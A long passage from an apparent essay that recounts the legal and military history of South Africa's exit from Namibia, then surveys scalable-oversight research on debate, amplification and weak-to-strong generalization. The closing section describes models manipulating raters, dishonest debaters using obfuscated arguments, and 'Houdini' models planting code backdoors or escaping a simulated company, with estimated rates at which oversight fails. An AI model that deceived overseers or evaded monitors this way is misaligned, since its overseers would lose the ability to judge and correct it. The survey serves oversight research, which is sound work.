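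He was right that hearing the evidence would have made the opinion harder to attack. It probably would not have changed the result, because nobody disputed the content of the laws or the refusal to report. A vote run partly by South Africa, whose rule was in question, would not have settled much either. Zafrulla Khan suggested that South Africa withdraw first and that the UN then hold the vote.

Even the two dissenting judges did not fully support South Africa. Fitzmaurice believed that the mandate was still in force, that South Africa could not annex the territory, and that it should try to arrange reporting to another body it could accept. The French judge André Gros thought South Africa ought to negotiate a trusteeship.

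### What other states had to do

The Court could not remove South Africa from Namibia, and it acknowledged that the Assembly had turned to the Security Council because the Assembly also lacked "the necessary powers to ensure the withdrawal of South Africa". It also acknowledged that declaring a situation illegal does not end it and can only be a first step. The next step was to make the occupation harder to sustain by asking other governments to stop treating it as lawful.

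By eleven votes to four, the Court held that UN members had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and do nothing to support it. In particular, they had to:

- refuse to make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, and stop applying existing ones that required active co-operation between governments there;
- send no diplomats or consuls to Namibia, and withdraw any consuls already there;
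- avoid economic dealings over Namibia that might entrench South Africa's hold on it.

The judges made exceptions to protect the inhabitants. Governments could still honour humanitarian treaties and recognise the births, deaths and marriages that South African officials registered. Otherwise every other country might have treated a married Namibian couple as unmarried.

These duties were narrower than sanctions. States could go on trading with South Africa itself, and the Court left any tougher measures to the Security Council, where South Africa's main trading partners had vetoes. Sture Petrén and Charles Onyeama, two judges who agreed that South Africa had to leave, voted against these duties because they thought they went too far. At the hearings, Fitzmaurice had asked the American lawyer whether ordinary international law obliged states to punish a lawbreaker, and the lawyer answered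 that it did not unless the Security Council ordered it.

South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed. By 1971 the supervisor had clearly called for it to leave, which is one of the conditions for a forced exit, but South Africa had not given up any control over the territory. It gave up control only nineteen years later, after a war and considerable outside pressure.

### The Chagos Islands

Britain has faced a similar ruling over the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. It separated them from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and later removed the inhabitants to make room for an American military base on Diego Garcia. In February 2019 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had to end its administration as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly gave it six months to leave, and Britain let the deadline pass. It did not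 sign a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty until May 2025, and the treaty let it keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years in return for annual payments. Both countries had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. In January 2026 US President Donald Trump attacked the deal, which his government had earlier welcomed, and the British bill to carry it out stalled in the House of Lords. Britain was still administering the islands in early 2026, seven years after the opinion.

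## Why South Africa left Namibia, 1971–1990

Six months after the Court told South Africa to leave, Namibia's contract workers went on strike. Most were Ovambo men from the far north who worked in the mines, fisheries and farms of the white-run south. The contract system did not let them choose their employers or bring their families. About 13,000 of them stopped work in December 1971 and January 1972, and many went home. Saunders thinks that the Court's opinion helped set off the strike, and that the strike probably helped move South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, towards concessions.

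Vorster's government had been planning to split Namibia into separate ethnic homelands. In 1972 he began discussing the territory with the UN Secretary-General, and his statements began to leave room for a single independent country. He still meant to choose who would govern it and, above all, to keep out the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main nationalist movement, which had been fighting a small guerrilla war since 1966. But by 1976 the General Assembly had recognised SWAPO as the sole representative of the Namibian people.

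The war grew after Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 and its colony Angola, Namibia's northern neighbour, prepared for independence. South African troops invaded Angola in 1975 to stop a Marxist movement, the MPLA, from taking power. Cuba sent soldiers to help the MPLA, and the South Africans withdrew early the next year. SWAPO could now use bases just across the border. South Africa organised a conference of ethnic representatives in Windhoek, Namibia's capital, to write a constitution for a government it would accept.

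### A plan for an election

In January 1976, the UN Security Council called for an election in Namibia under UN control. South Africa would not hand the territory over to the UN before the election, so five Western members of the Council sought a compromise. These were the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Canada, known as the Contact Group, and they began talks with South Africa and SWAPO in 1977. They proposed that South Africa keep running and policing Namibia until independence, while UN soldiers and officials monitored the election.

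The five governments told Vorster that if he gave power to a government without SWAPO, the war would go on and no other state would recognise the result. They also warned him that they might not be able to resist demands in the Security Council for mandatory trade sanctions. Three of the five had vetoes and could have blocked sanctions indefinitely, but according to Saunders, Vorster took the threat seriously.

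South Africa accepted the plan in April 1978. Nine days later its forces attacked a SWAPO camp at Cassinga, in Angola, and killed several hundred people, many of them civilians. Saunders suspects that the government partly hoped the raid would make SWAPO reject the plan. Neighbouring African states persuaded SWAPO to accept the plan, and in September the Security Council adopted it as Resolution 435. The plan provided for a ceasefire, a UN force, and an assembly elected by Namibians to write a constitution before independence.

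### Ten years of delay

P. W. Botha, who replaced Vorster that same month, was closer to the army and thought it could beat SWAPO. In December 1978 South Africa held its own election in Namibia, without SWAPO, and put the winners in office. It also raised a series of objections to the UN plan, including doubts that the UN could supervise an election fairly. Those doubts were reasonable, because the General Assembly had already named SWAPO the sole representative of the Namibian people.

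The Contact Group revised the plan to meet many of these objections. It agreed that the UN would monitor SWAPO's bases in Angola and Zambia, and in 1982 it added principles for the future constitution, which the assembly would have to adopt by a two-thirds majority. Kaela argues in *Behind Linkage Diplomacy* that the Western governments had their own reasons for this. The principles protected private property, and the governments also wanted an electoral system that would make it hard for SWAPO, which they thought too friendly to Moscow, to win two-thirds of the seats.

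South Africa had reason to fear the vote, because Robert Mugabe's guerrilla movement had won a landslide in neighbouring Zimbabwe in 1980 and SWAPO looked likely to do the same in Namibia. By 1982 the South African government said the plan no longer worried it, but it had found another reason to delay.

Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, wanted Cuban troops out of Angola and made their departure a condition of Namibian independence, a policy known as linkage. Chester Crocker, the US official in charge of African policy, argued that South Africa would never leave Namibia without something like this in return. The Security Council rejected linkage in 1983 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. In November 1985, Kaela reports, the UN Secretary-General wrote to South Africa that the only thing left to settle was a date for the ceasefire. South Africa offered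 to start on 1 August 1986 if Angola agreed to send the Cubans home, but Angola did not agree.

In practice, linkage was circular. Angola kept the Cubans largely because South Africa kept attacking it, and South Africa gave the Cubans as its reason for staying in Namibia. By Saunders's figures, Angola had 19,000 Cuban troops in 1979, 31,000 in 1984 and 50,000 by early 1988. Saunders's *The South Africa-Angola Talks, 1976-1984* uses South African archives to show that South African and Angolan representatives met many times during these years. In February 1984 they agreed on a South African withdrawal from southern Angola, but it did not last.

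The United States also vetoed UN sanctions against South Africa, partly on the grounds that South Africa had never rejected Resolution 435 and might still carry it out. South Africa's acceptance of the plan in 1978 thus helped protect it from sanctions while it ignored the plan.

### What it cost to stay

South Africa once ruled Namibia cheaply and made money from its diamonds and copper, but by the late 1980s staying there was expensive. The most detailed figures are in Saunders's 1990 paper and Saney's 2014 doctoral thesis on Cuba's part in the war, *From Soweto to Cuito Cuanavale*.

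| Cost to South Africa | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| War in Angola, 1987 | About R1.5 billion a year | Saunders |
| Direct subsidy to Namibia, 1987 | Over R300 million | Saunders |
| Official defence budget, 1987–88 | R6.7 billion | Saney |
| Official defence budget, 1988–89 | R8.2 billion | Saney |
| Capital leaving the country, 1985–88 | About R25 billion ($10 billion) | Saney |

The war figure is only an estimate. One Afrikaner newspaper put the cost at five million rand a day, or about R1.8 billion a year, while an opposition member of parliament put it at one million a day. If Saunders's figures are right, the war and the subsidy together came to about R1.8 billion, more than a quarter of the official defence budget.

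South Africa could still find the money, as it did when it raised defence spending by over a fifth in 1988, but this was getting harder. The economy grew by an average of only 1.4% a year between 1980 and 1988. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and South Africa had to suspend some of its debt repayments. Namibia played little part in the banks' decision, which was mainly a reaction to the revolt that began in South Africa's black townships in 1984 and to the government's response.

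In 1986 the US Congress overrode Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions on South Africa to punish it for apartheid. The sanctions also applied to Namibia because South Africa was occupying it. Rössing Uranium, which supplied about a fifth of Namibia's revenue, was already struggling to sell its uranium because its foreign customers were under pressure not to renew their contracts. Independence would end these restrictions.

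The army was also overstretched. At one point the government had 35,000 soldiers in 96 townships, according to Saney. White families were growing less willing to send conscripts to Angola, and the Dutch Reformed Church, which usually supported the government, asked what the conscripts were doing there. By one South African estimate, 715 South Africans and 12,000 people on SWAPO's side died in the whole war.

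### Cuito Cuanavale and the march to the border

In July 1987 the Angolan army launched an attack in south-eastern Angola on UNITA, a rebel movement that South Africa and the United States supported. South Africa sent in about 3,000 troops. They crushed the Angolan advance at the Lomba River and pushed the survivors back to the small town of Cuito Cuanavale.

In November the Security Council demanded that South Africa leave Angola. Crocker assured the South African ambassador that the United States had kept serious penalties out of the resolution. The historian Piero Gleijeses quotes this message in the Mail & Guardian's *Cuito Cuanavale revisited* (2007), which draws on American documents and on Cuban archives closed to other foreign scholars.

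Ten days before the resolution, Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had decided to send Angola his best pilots and aircraft, modern tanks and about 15,000 more soldiers. Cuban troops helped the Angolans hold Cuito Cuanavale, and South Africa's last major attack on the town failed on 23 March 1988.

People still argue over who won at Cuito Cuanavale. According to South African History Online, one school holds that South Africa tried and failed to take the town, and the other that it wanted only to halt the Angolans and stop them from using the airstrip. The Namibian calls the outcome a stalemate. The number of Cubans in the town is also disputed. Gleijeses writes that 1,500 reinforced it, while defenceWeb's *The fog of war*, which relies on South African intelligence, finds no sign of more than about 150.

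The Cuban build-up that followed near the Namibian border mattered more for Namibia. Large Cuban columns moved south through a different part of Angola, and the chief of the South African army announced that they were within 60 kilometres of the border by late May. Engineers had built new airstrips in southern Angola, and in June the senior South African official in Namibia admitted that Cuban jets were flying over the territory. South Africa could not easily replace any aircraft it lost, because the Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on it in 1977.

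South Africa, Angola and Cuba had begun formal talks in London in early May, with Crocker as mediator. At a round in Cairo in late June, the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, still insisted that all the Cubans leave Angola before South Africa left Namibia. Crocker asked the head of the Cuban delegation, Jorge Risquet, whether the Cuban troops would stop at the border. Risquet said that he didn't want to threaten or reassure him, and that only an agreement on Namibia's independence could guarantee that they would stop.

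The next day, 27 June, after a South African attack on Cuban troops, Cuban jets bombed South African positions at the Calueque dam, 11 kilometres north of the border, killing twelve conscripts. A few hours later the South Africans blew up a nearby bridge. The CIA thought they wanted to make it harder for the Cubans to reach Namibia.

### The accords and the handover

In July the three governments agreed on principles for a settlement. South Africa would carry out Resolution 435, and Cuba would withdraw from Angola in stages. *Brief Report No.69* (Africa Portal, 2023), a South African analysis written at the time, describes Castro's commitment to a total withdrawal as an important gain, because the short-lived 1984 agreement had not involved Cuba.

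The last South African troops left Angola on 30 August. On 22 December the three governments signed the final accords in New York. The UN plan would begin on 1 April 1989, and the Cubans would have 27 months from that date to leave Angola. South Africa had first wanted the Cubans out before its own troops left Namibia, and later wanted them out within two years. Saunders calculates that under the final terms, 25,000 Cubans would still be in Angola when the last South African soldiers left Namibia.

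In return, South Africa got Angola's agreement to close the camps of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid. By Kaela's account, 5,000 to 6,000 ANC fighters and refugees had to move elsewhere. SWAPO had no seat at the talks, so South Africa could deny that SWAPO had won anything by fighting.

The UN's part nearly failed on the first day. The Security Council had cut the military force from 7,500 to 4,650, and few of the soldiers had arrived by 1 April. Several hundred SWAPO fighters were in northern Namibia or on their way in, although the accords had required them to stay well inside Angola. The UN had hardly any troops of its own in the north, so it had to rely on the South African army, which it was there to supervise. The UN's representative, Martti Ahtisaari, let South African units leave their bases, and they killed more than 300 of the fighters in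 about nine days.

The plan survived, and South Africa ran the election in November 1989, which needed UN certification as free and fair. South Africa later admitted that it had secretly spent more than R100 million supporting SWAPO's opponents. About 97% of registered voters took part. SWAPO won 57% of the vote and 41 of the 72 seats, seven short of the two-thirds it needed to write the constitution alone. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, with SWAPO's leader, Sam Nujoma, as president.

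### Who made South Africa go?

Gleijeses gives most of the credit to Cuba. According to the publisher's summary of his *Visions of Freedom*, Cuba's victory in Angola forced South Africa to grant Namibia independence. His evidence is unusually rich, though hard to check. In the Wilson Center's *Inside the Closed Cuban Archives*, he explains that he is the only foreign scholar Cuba has allowed to work in its closed archives, and that he had to negotiate permission to copy documents and post them online. Gleijeses (2013) added that he had since studied the South African archives and that they supported his account.

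Saney found stronger evidence on the South African side. In 2006 he obtained minutes of the State Security Council, the group of ministers, generals and officials around P. W. Botha. On 25 July 1988 Botha told the council that the military situation was the worst the country had recently faced. He said that South Africa could no longer stay in Namibia on the current basis, and that he would fight the Cubans only if there was no alternative. The meeting was secret, so Botha had no reason to give Cuba undue credit. But he also mentioned the cost of defending Namibia and the unwillingness of Namibians to fight SWAPO, so the minutes do not support the claim that Cuban arms were the only cause.

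Saunders (2015), in *Namibia's liberation struggle and resistance*, makes the strongest criticism of Gleijeses. He accepts that the Cuban reinforcements changed the balance in southern Angola, but points out that the South African army was never routed and could probably have defeated an invasion of Namibia. Cuba had in any case secretly agreed with the Soviet Union not to attempt one. Saunders also argues that by 1988 South Africa had accepted for over a decade that it would have to leave, and was arguing only about terms.

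Saunders is right that the army could have fought on. But Botha did not know about the secret agreement, and Risquet took care not to reassure the Americans. Botha had to decide whether to risk a much larger war, which could kill hundreds of conscripts and destroy aircraft he could not replace, for a territory he might have to give up anyway.

The point about terms is weaker. South Africa gave up very little by accepting independence in principle, since it then delayed independence for ten years. As late as March 1988, a South African newspaper reported that the government was offering to withdraw its troops "into Namibia — not from Namibia". Saunders himself later wrote, in *Decolonization in Southern Africa* (2017), that the government engaged in the 1988 negotiations only after a "severe set-back" in Angola.

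American mediation is harder to credit, because the United States had helped create the deadlock it then resolved. Linkage gave South Africa an excuse for six years of delay. It also gave Botha something to show his voters in 1988, when the right-wing Conservative Party was calling the settlement a plan to destroy South Africa. Crocker was a skilful mediator, and the American presidential election that November helped him. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate, had promised to drop linkage and stop arming UNITA, so South Africa had a good reason to settle while Reagan was in office.

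The Soviet Union's retreat under Mikhail Gorbachev helps to explain why the two sides could agree. The Soviet Union had sent Angola about $1 billion worth of arms in 1987 and wanted to spend less, so it encouraged Angola and Cuba to compromise. South African ministers also grew less afraid of a SWAPO government as the Soviet Union lost interest in the region. Castro had decided on the Cuban advance himself, so the Soviet retreat does not explain it.

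SWAPO lost most of its battles. By the last years of the war it posed little military threat inside Namibia, and Saunders thinks South Africa might have been less willing to leave if SWAPO had been winning. But SWAPO always found new recruits, so South Africa had to keep paying for the war, and no government South Africa set up in Windhoek won enough support to replace SWAPO.

South African ministers also expected to keep a good deal of influence, because any Namibian government would have to be careful not to antagonize South Africa. Namibia bought about 90% of its food and manufactured goods from South Africa, along with the coal for its power stations, and its railways connected to the South African network. Most of its exports went through Walvis Bay, the only deep-water port on the coast, which South Africa intended to keep.

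These explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. SWAPO's persistence and the shortage of credit made Namibia expensive to keep, and South Africa risked less by leaving because the Soviet Union was retreating and South Africa had a hold over Namibia's economy. These conditions were all in place, or nearly so, by the end of 1987, but South Africa had still not agreed to a date for leaving. The Cuban advance probably explains why it agreed to one in 1988 rather than some years later.

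### If South Africa had owned the territory

The UN does not play a large part in any of these explanations. Its contribution is clearer if we suppose that South Africa had lawfully annexed Namibia, in 1920 or when Smuts asked permission in 1946. Saunders thinks the question of independence would then probably never have arisen. Namibia would have been a fifth province, and its black inhabitants would have shared the position of black South Africans, who got the vote in 1994 but not a separate state.

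Walvis Bay is close to a real test of this. Britain annexed the port in 1878, before Germany took the land around it, and it later passed to the Cape Colony and then to South Africa. Because it had never been German, it never became part of the mandate. South Africa kept it when Namibia became independent and handed it over only in 1994, a few weeks before South Africa's first democratic election ended white rule. South Africa therefore held the part of the Namibian coast it had a legal claim to own for four years longer than the rest.

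The test isn't perfect, because South Africa kept Walvis Bay partly for being the most useful part of the coast. The UN had not simply accepted South Africa's title either, since the Security Council had called in 1978 for the port's return to Namibia. Lawful ownership also does not always keep a state from leaving a territory. France regarded Algeria as part of France and still left in 1962, after a long war.

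Namibia's separate legal status also let the South African government leave without admitting anything about apartheid at home. Pik Botha could tell white voters that Namibia was a different country, whose people had to decide their own future. He could hardly have said that about a province, because black South Africans would have asked why the same did not apply to them.

The mandate also affected what Cuba asked for. In 1984 South Africa and Angola had negotiated only the withdrawal of South African troops from Angola. In 1988 the Cubans and Angolans insisted on Resolution 435, the UN plan for Namibian independence. The plan was ten years old, South Africa had accepted it, and the UN had already settled most of the details, so the negotiators could concentrate on dates and troops. Without a mandate there would have been no such plan, and a South African setback in Angola might have led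 only to another withdrawal from Angola.

The UN was much less successful with sanctions. Its rulings that the occupation was illegal gave other governments grounds to impose them, and the fear of sanctions helped persuade South Africa to sign in 1978. But the Security Council never imposed trade sanctions over Namibia, because South Africa's trading partners blocked them. The measures that hurt South Africa most in the 1980s came from banks, the US Congress and foreign customers, largely in response to apartheid in South Africa itself. The Security Council did impose an arms embargo, but that was also mainly a response to repression inside South Africa and its attacks on neighbouring countries.

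### How Namibia does on the test

For most of the period, South Africa wanted to stay in Namibia, or at least to leave behind a government of its choosing. It could have stayed longer in 1988, since its army was undefeated and held the whole territory, but staying would have done it much more harm than before. The UN, as supervisor, had called for it to leave since 1966.

South Africa also gave up real control. Its old enemy, SWAPO, took over the treasury, the police and the army. South Africa kept Walvis Bay for four years and a strong economic hold for much longer, so the handover was less complete than the French departure from Syria. But it could no longer decide who governed Namibia.

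South Africa would very probably have stayed in Namibia longer without the UN's pressure. Cuba might still have fought it in Angola, and the banks might still have refused it loans. But without the UN's refusal to let it annex the territory, and without Resolution 435, South Africa would have had no obvious reason to respond to those pressures by giving up Namibia. It could have left Angola, cut its costs and kept the territory, perhaps until apartheid ended.

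The last condition was plainly not met. Cuba supplied the military force, with Soviet weapons, and foreign banks and governments supplied much of the financial pressure. South Africa was therefore forced out of Namibia with others' help, and this is a clearer case of forced exit than Syria, Togoland or Nauru. South Africa left more than 23 years after the General Assembly ended the mandate.

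## Methods for supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor, 2016–2026

In Namibia, the UN understood what South Africa was doing but lacked the power to stop it. Researchers on scalable oversight mostly study the reverse problem. They usually assume that people can still retrain an AI system or switch it off, but may be unable to tell whether its work is good.

### Training on judgments

Companies first train a language model to predict text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities. They then adjust its behaviour, usually with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes this as a default step in building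 such models, and points out that it assumes the raters can recognise good work.

That assumption fails on hard enough tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person cannot tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. The rating is then partly a guess, and training rewards whatever looks right to the rater. The rater is in the same position as the supervisor who could not understand the plans for the dam.

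A supervisor who cannot judge an AI's decision directly can wait for its results, but this is slow. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) notes that an economic policy could be judged by watching the economy for several years, which is far too long for training. Developers therefore tend to use a quick substitute, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model trained hard on users' ratings may learn to manipulate them into giving high ones.

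*Concrete problems in AI safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), treated scalable oversight mainly as a problem of making good use of scarce human attention. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Checking a sample of the work helps a supervisor who is short of time, but not one who would misjudge the sample.

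### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI to find the mistakes that a person would miss. The basic game has four steps:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
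4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose the question is whether the dam will flood any villages. Model A says it will not, and Model B names a village that it will flood. A replies that the village is above the planned waterline, and B cites a page of the survey showing that it is nine metres below. The judge can settle the question by comparing the village's elevation with the height of the waterline, without understanding the rest of the plans.

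The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' paper, that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent wherever the opponent probes it, and a single inconsistency is enough to refute it. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, offers some support. Suppose A states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. B says the total is wrong. A must then split the total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, so B picks a wrong one and A has to split it again. After about 30 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number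 is prime, which the judge can check.

With ideal debaters, a judge of this kind could settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who can only check finished solutions is limited to NP, a class believed to be smaller when Irving and colleagues wrote.

The prime-number debate works only if B knows which half is wrong, and finding out could take B an enormous amount of computation. In the protocols introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original scheme handled badly.

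In the first experiment, a very small one in 2018, Irving and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two AI players chose the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the program chose the honest player's digit in 88.9% of cases. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to name its false digit in advance.

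The judge in this experiment lacked information, which Irving and colleagues used as a stand-in for weaker reasoning. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) made a similar substitution with human debaters, who quoted from a story that the judge could not read. These results are encouraging for supervisors who have not seen the evidence, but less informative about supervisors who have seen it all and cannot follow it, since the judges would presumably have understood the story if allowed to read it.

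Irving and colleagues listed many ways debate could fail. People may believe whatever fits their opinions. They may follow every step of a hundred-statement debate and still lose track of the whole. Some conclusions depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence, which is difficult when a debate follows a single line of argument. If one model is much stronger than the other, it may make false statements that its opponent cannot expose.

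Another worry is the obfuscated argument, which is so long and tangled that an honest opponent can tell it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. This directly threatens the claim about lying, because the liar no longer faces a precise refutation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* left it to later research on harder questions to find out how often this happens.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can steer what the judge learns about other matters by choosing among winning arguments.

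### Splitting the task

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in the same year as debate. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do a little better than the model alone, so their answers can be used to train it. The improved model then helps with harder questions, and the process repeats.

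For the dam, the person might ask how high the water will rise, which villages lie in the valley, and the elevation of each. This works if the person thinks of the right questions. In a debate, the opposing model has to find the weak point, which helps when there are too many possible questions for anyone to go through.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question. But a short program split the questions, because these problems came with a known way to split them, so the experiment did not test whether people can split real problems.

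*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by the AI researcher William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. A step can look fine to someone who does not know how the rest of the argument depends on it.

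Debate and amplification also fit poorly with current practice. Dung and Mai note that both assume a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas companies now give models most of their abilities in pretraining and adjust their behaviour later.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used pretrained models to test how much a strong model could learn from a supervisor's poor judgments, rather than trying to improve those judgments. They replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model so that they could run the test without waiting for superhuman systems.

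They first trained the small model on correct answers, then used its own answers to new questions, mistakes included, to train a much larger model, the student. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student score − weak supervisor score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak supervisor score)

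Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, for a score of 0.6. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

Because this is a fraction, the same result can mean very different shortfalls. If the ceiling were 95% and the student again recovered 0.6 of the gap, it would get 81% of the questions right, which is 14 points below the ceiling rather than 8.

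On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. This is probably because GPT-4 already knew how to do the tasks from pretraining, so the supervisor's answers mainly had to indicate which task to do, and they could do that even with many mistakes. When Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

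The results were much weaker for reward modelling, where the student had to learn which ChatGPT answers people preferred. This is a bad sign, because companies rely on reward models to train AI with human feedback. No single technique worked well on every kind of task.

Burns and colleagues also explained why their test might be too easy. The large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who were good at the tasks, so human-level ability was easy to bring out. A superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to bring out, because nobody has written examples of it. Such a model would also be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes instead of correcting them.

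Researchers still use the test. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same three steps and formula. But the formula needs a ceiling, which requires correct answers, so nobody could calculate it for a superhuman model on a task that people cannot grade.

The theory suggests that a poor supervisor still seriously limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective. It also warns that a student trained for too long will start to fit its supervisor's errors.

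### As the gap grows

A method that works for a slightly stronger system may fail for a much stronger one. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested this on image recognition by training the same strong student with weak supervisors of different quality. When the supervisor was nearly as good as the student's ceiling, the student recovered a good share of the gap between them. That share fell steadily as the supervisor got worse, so the student ended up further below its ceiling both because the gap was wider and because it recovered less of it.

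In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on many kinds of task. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Earlier studies had found that judges did better with debate, but in those studies the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model argue for the answer it preferred, which is more realistic.

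*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate had no consistent overall advantage in that arrangement. Debate helped the judges when the strong model was wrong and hurt them when the model was right. An overseer might accept that trade-off if the model's mistakes were rare but dangerous.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a contest between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", a model that tries to defeat the oversight. They played many models against each other in four games and gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

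Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with a general capability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. A model rated 400 points higher there may be only slightly better or far better at a particular game. They modelled the relationship as a line that is flat for models too weak to play, rises as models improve, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

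They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. Using the best number of steps for each game, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability.

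| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than chance, because a judge who flips a coin picks the correct side half the time. The estimates for the other three games are far lower, but a Guard playing those games at random almost always loses.

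Some of the debate results were more hopeful, since stronger models made better judges and stronger debaters were no better at persuading judges. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. The better judges may simply have known more of the answers, which would not help with a question beyond any judge's knowledge.

These are rough figures from simple games with models from early 2025 or earlier, and the models were following instructions to deceive or escape. I would put more weight on the direction than on the exact percentages, since the estimated success rates generally fall further as the capability gap widens.

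Engels and colleagues also consider oversight that has to succeed repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that 14 attempts in a row succeed is slightly under half.

### Judges who believe the machine

Most of these contests used AI judges, but Recchia and colleagues studied human judges who knew that the model they were checking was usually right. The researchers chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few people could answer from their own knowledge.

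In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to a language model about them, and could then change their answers. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers without checking them.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much as in a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found the same benefit with AI judges.

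The second study gave people a better chance. Its 106 participants worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Those with the list averaged 73%, and those without it averaged 74%.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and participants may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Offering some participants $15 for every correct answer did not solve the problem.

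Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that an overseer should sometimes form an opinion before hearing the system's.

Recchia and colleagues also revisited a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

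### Calibrated conservatism

Experiments like these can only show how a method performed on the cases somebody tried. Some researchers look for methods with a mathematical guarantee. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer one for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Their method works while the agent is in use, not during training:

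1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. The options always include a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. A group of weaker overseers scores every option.
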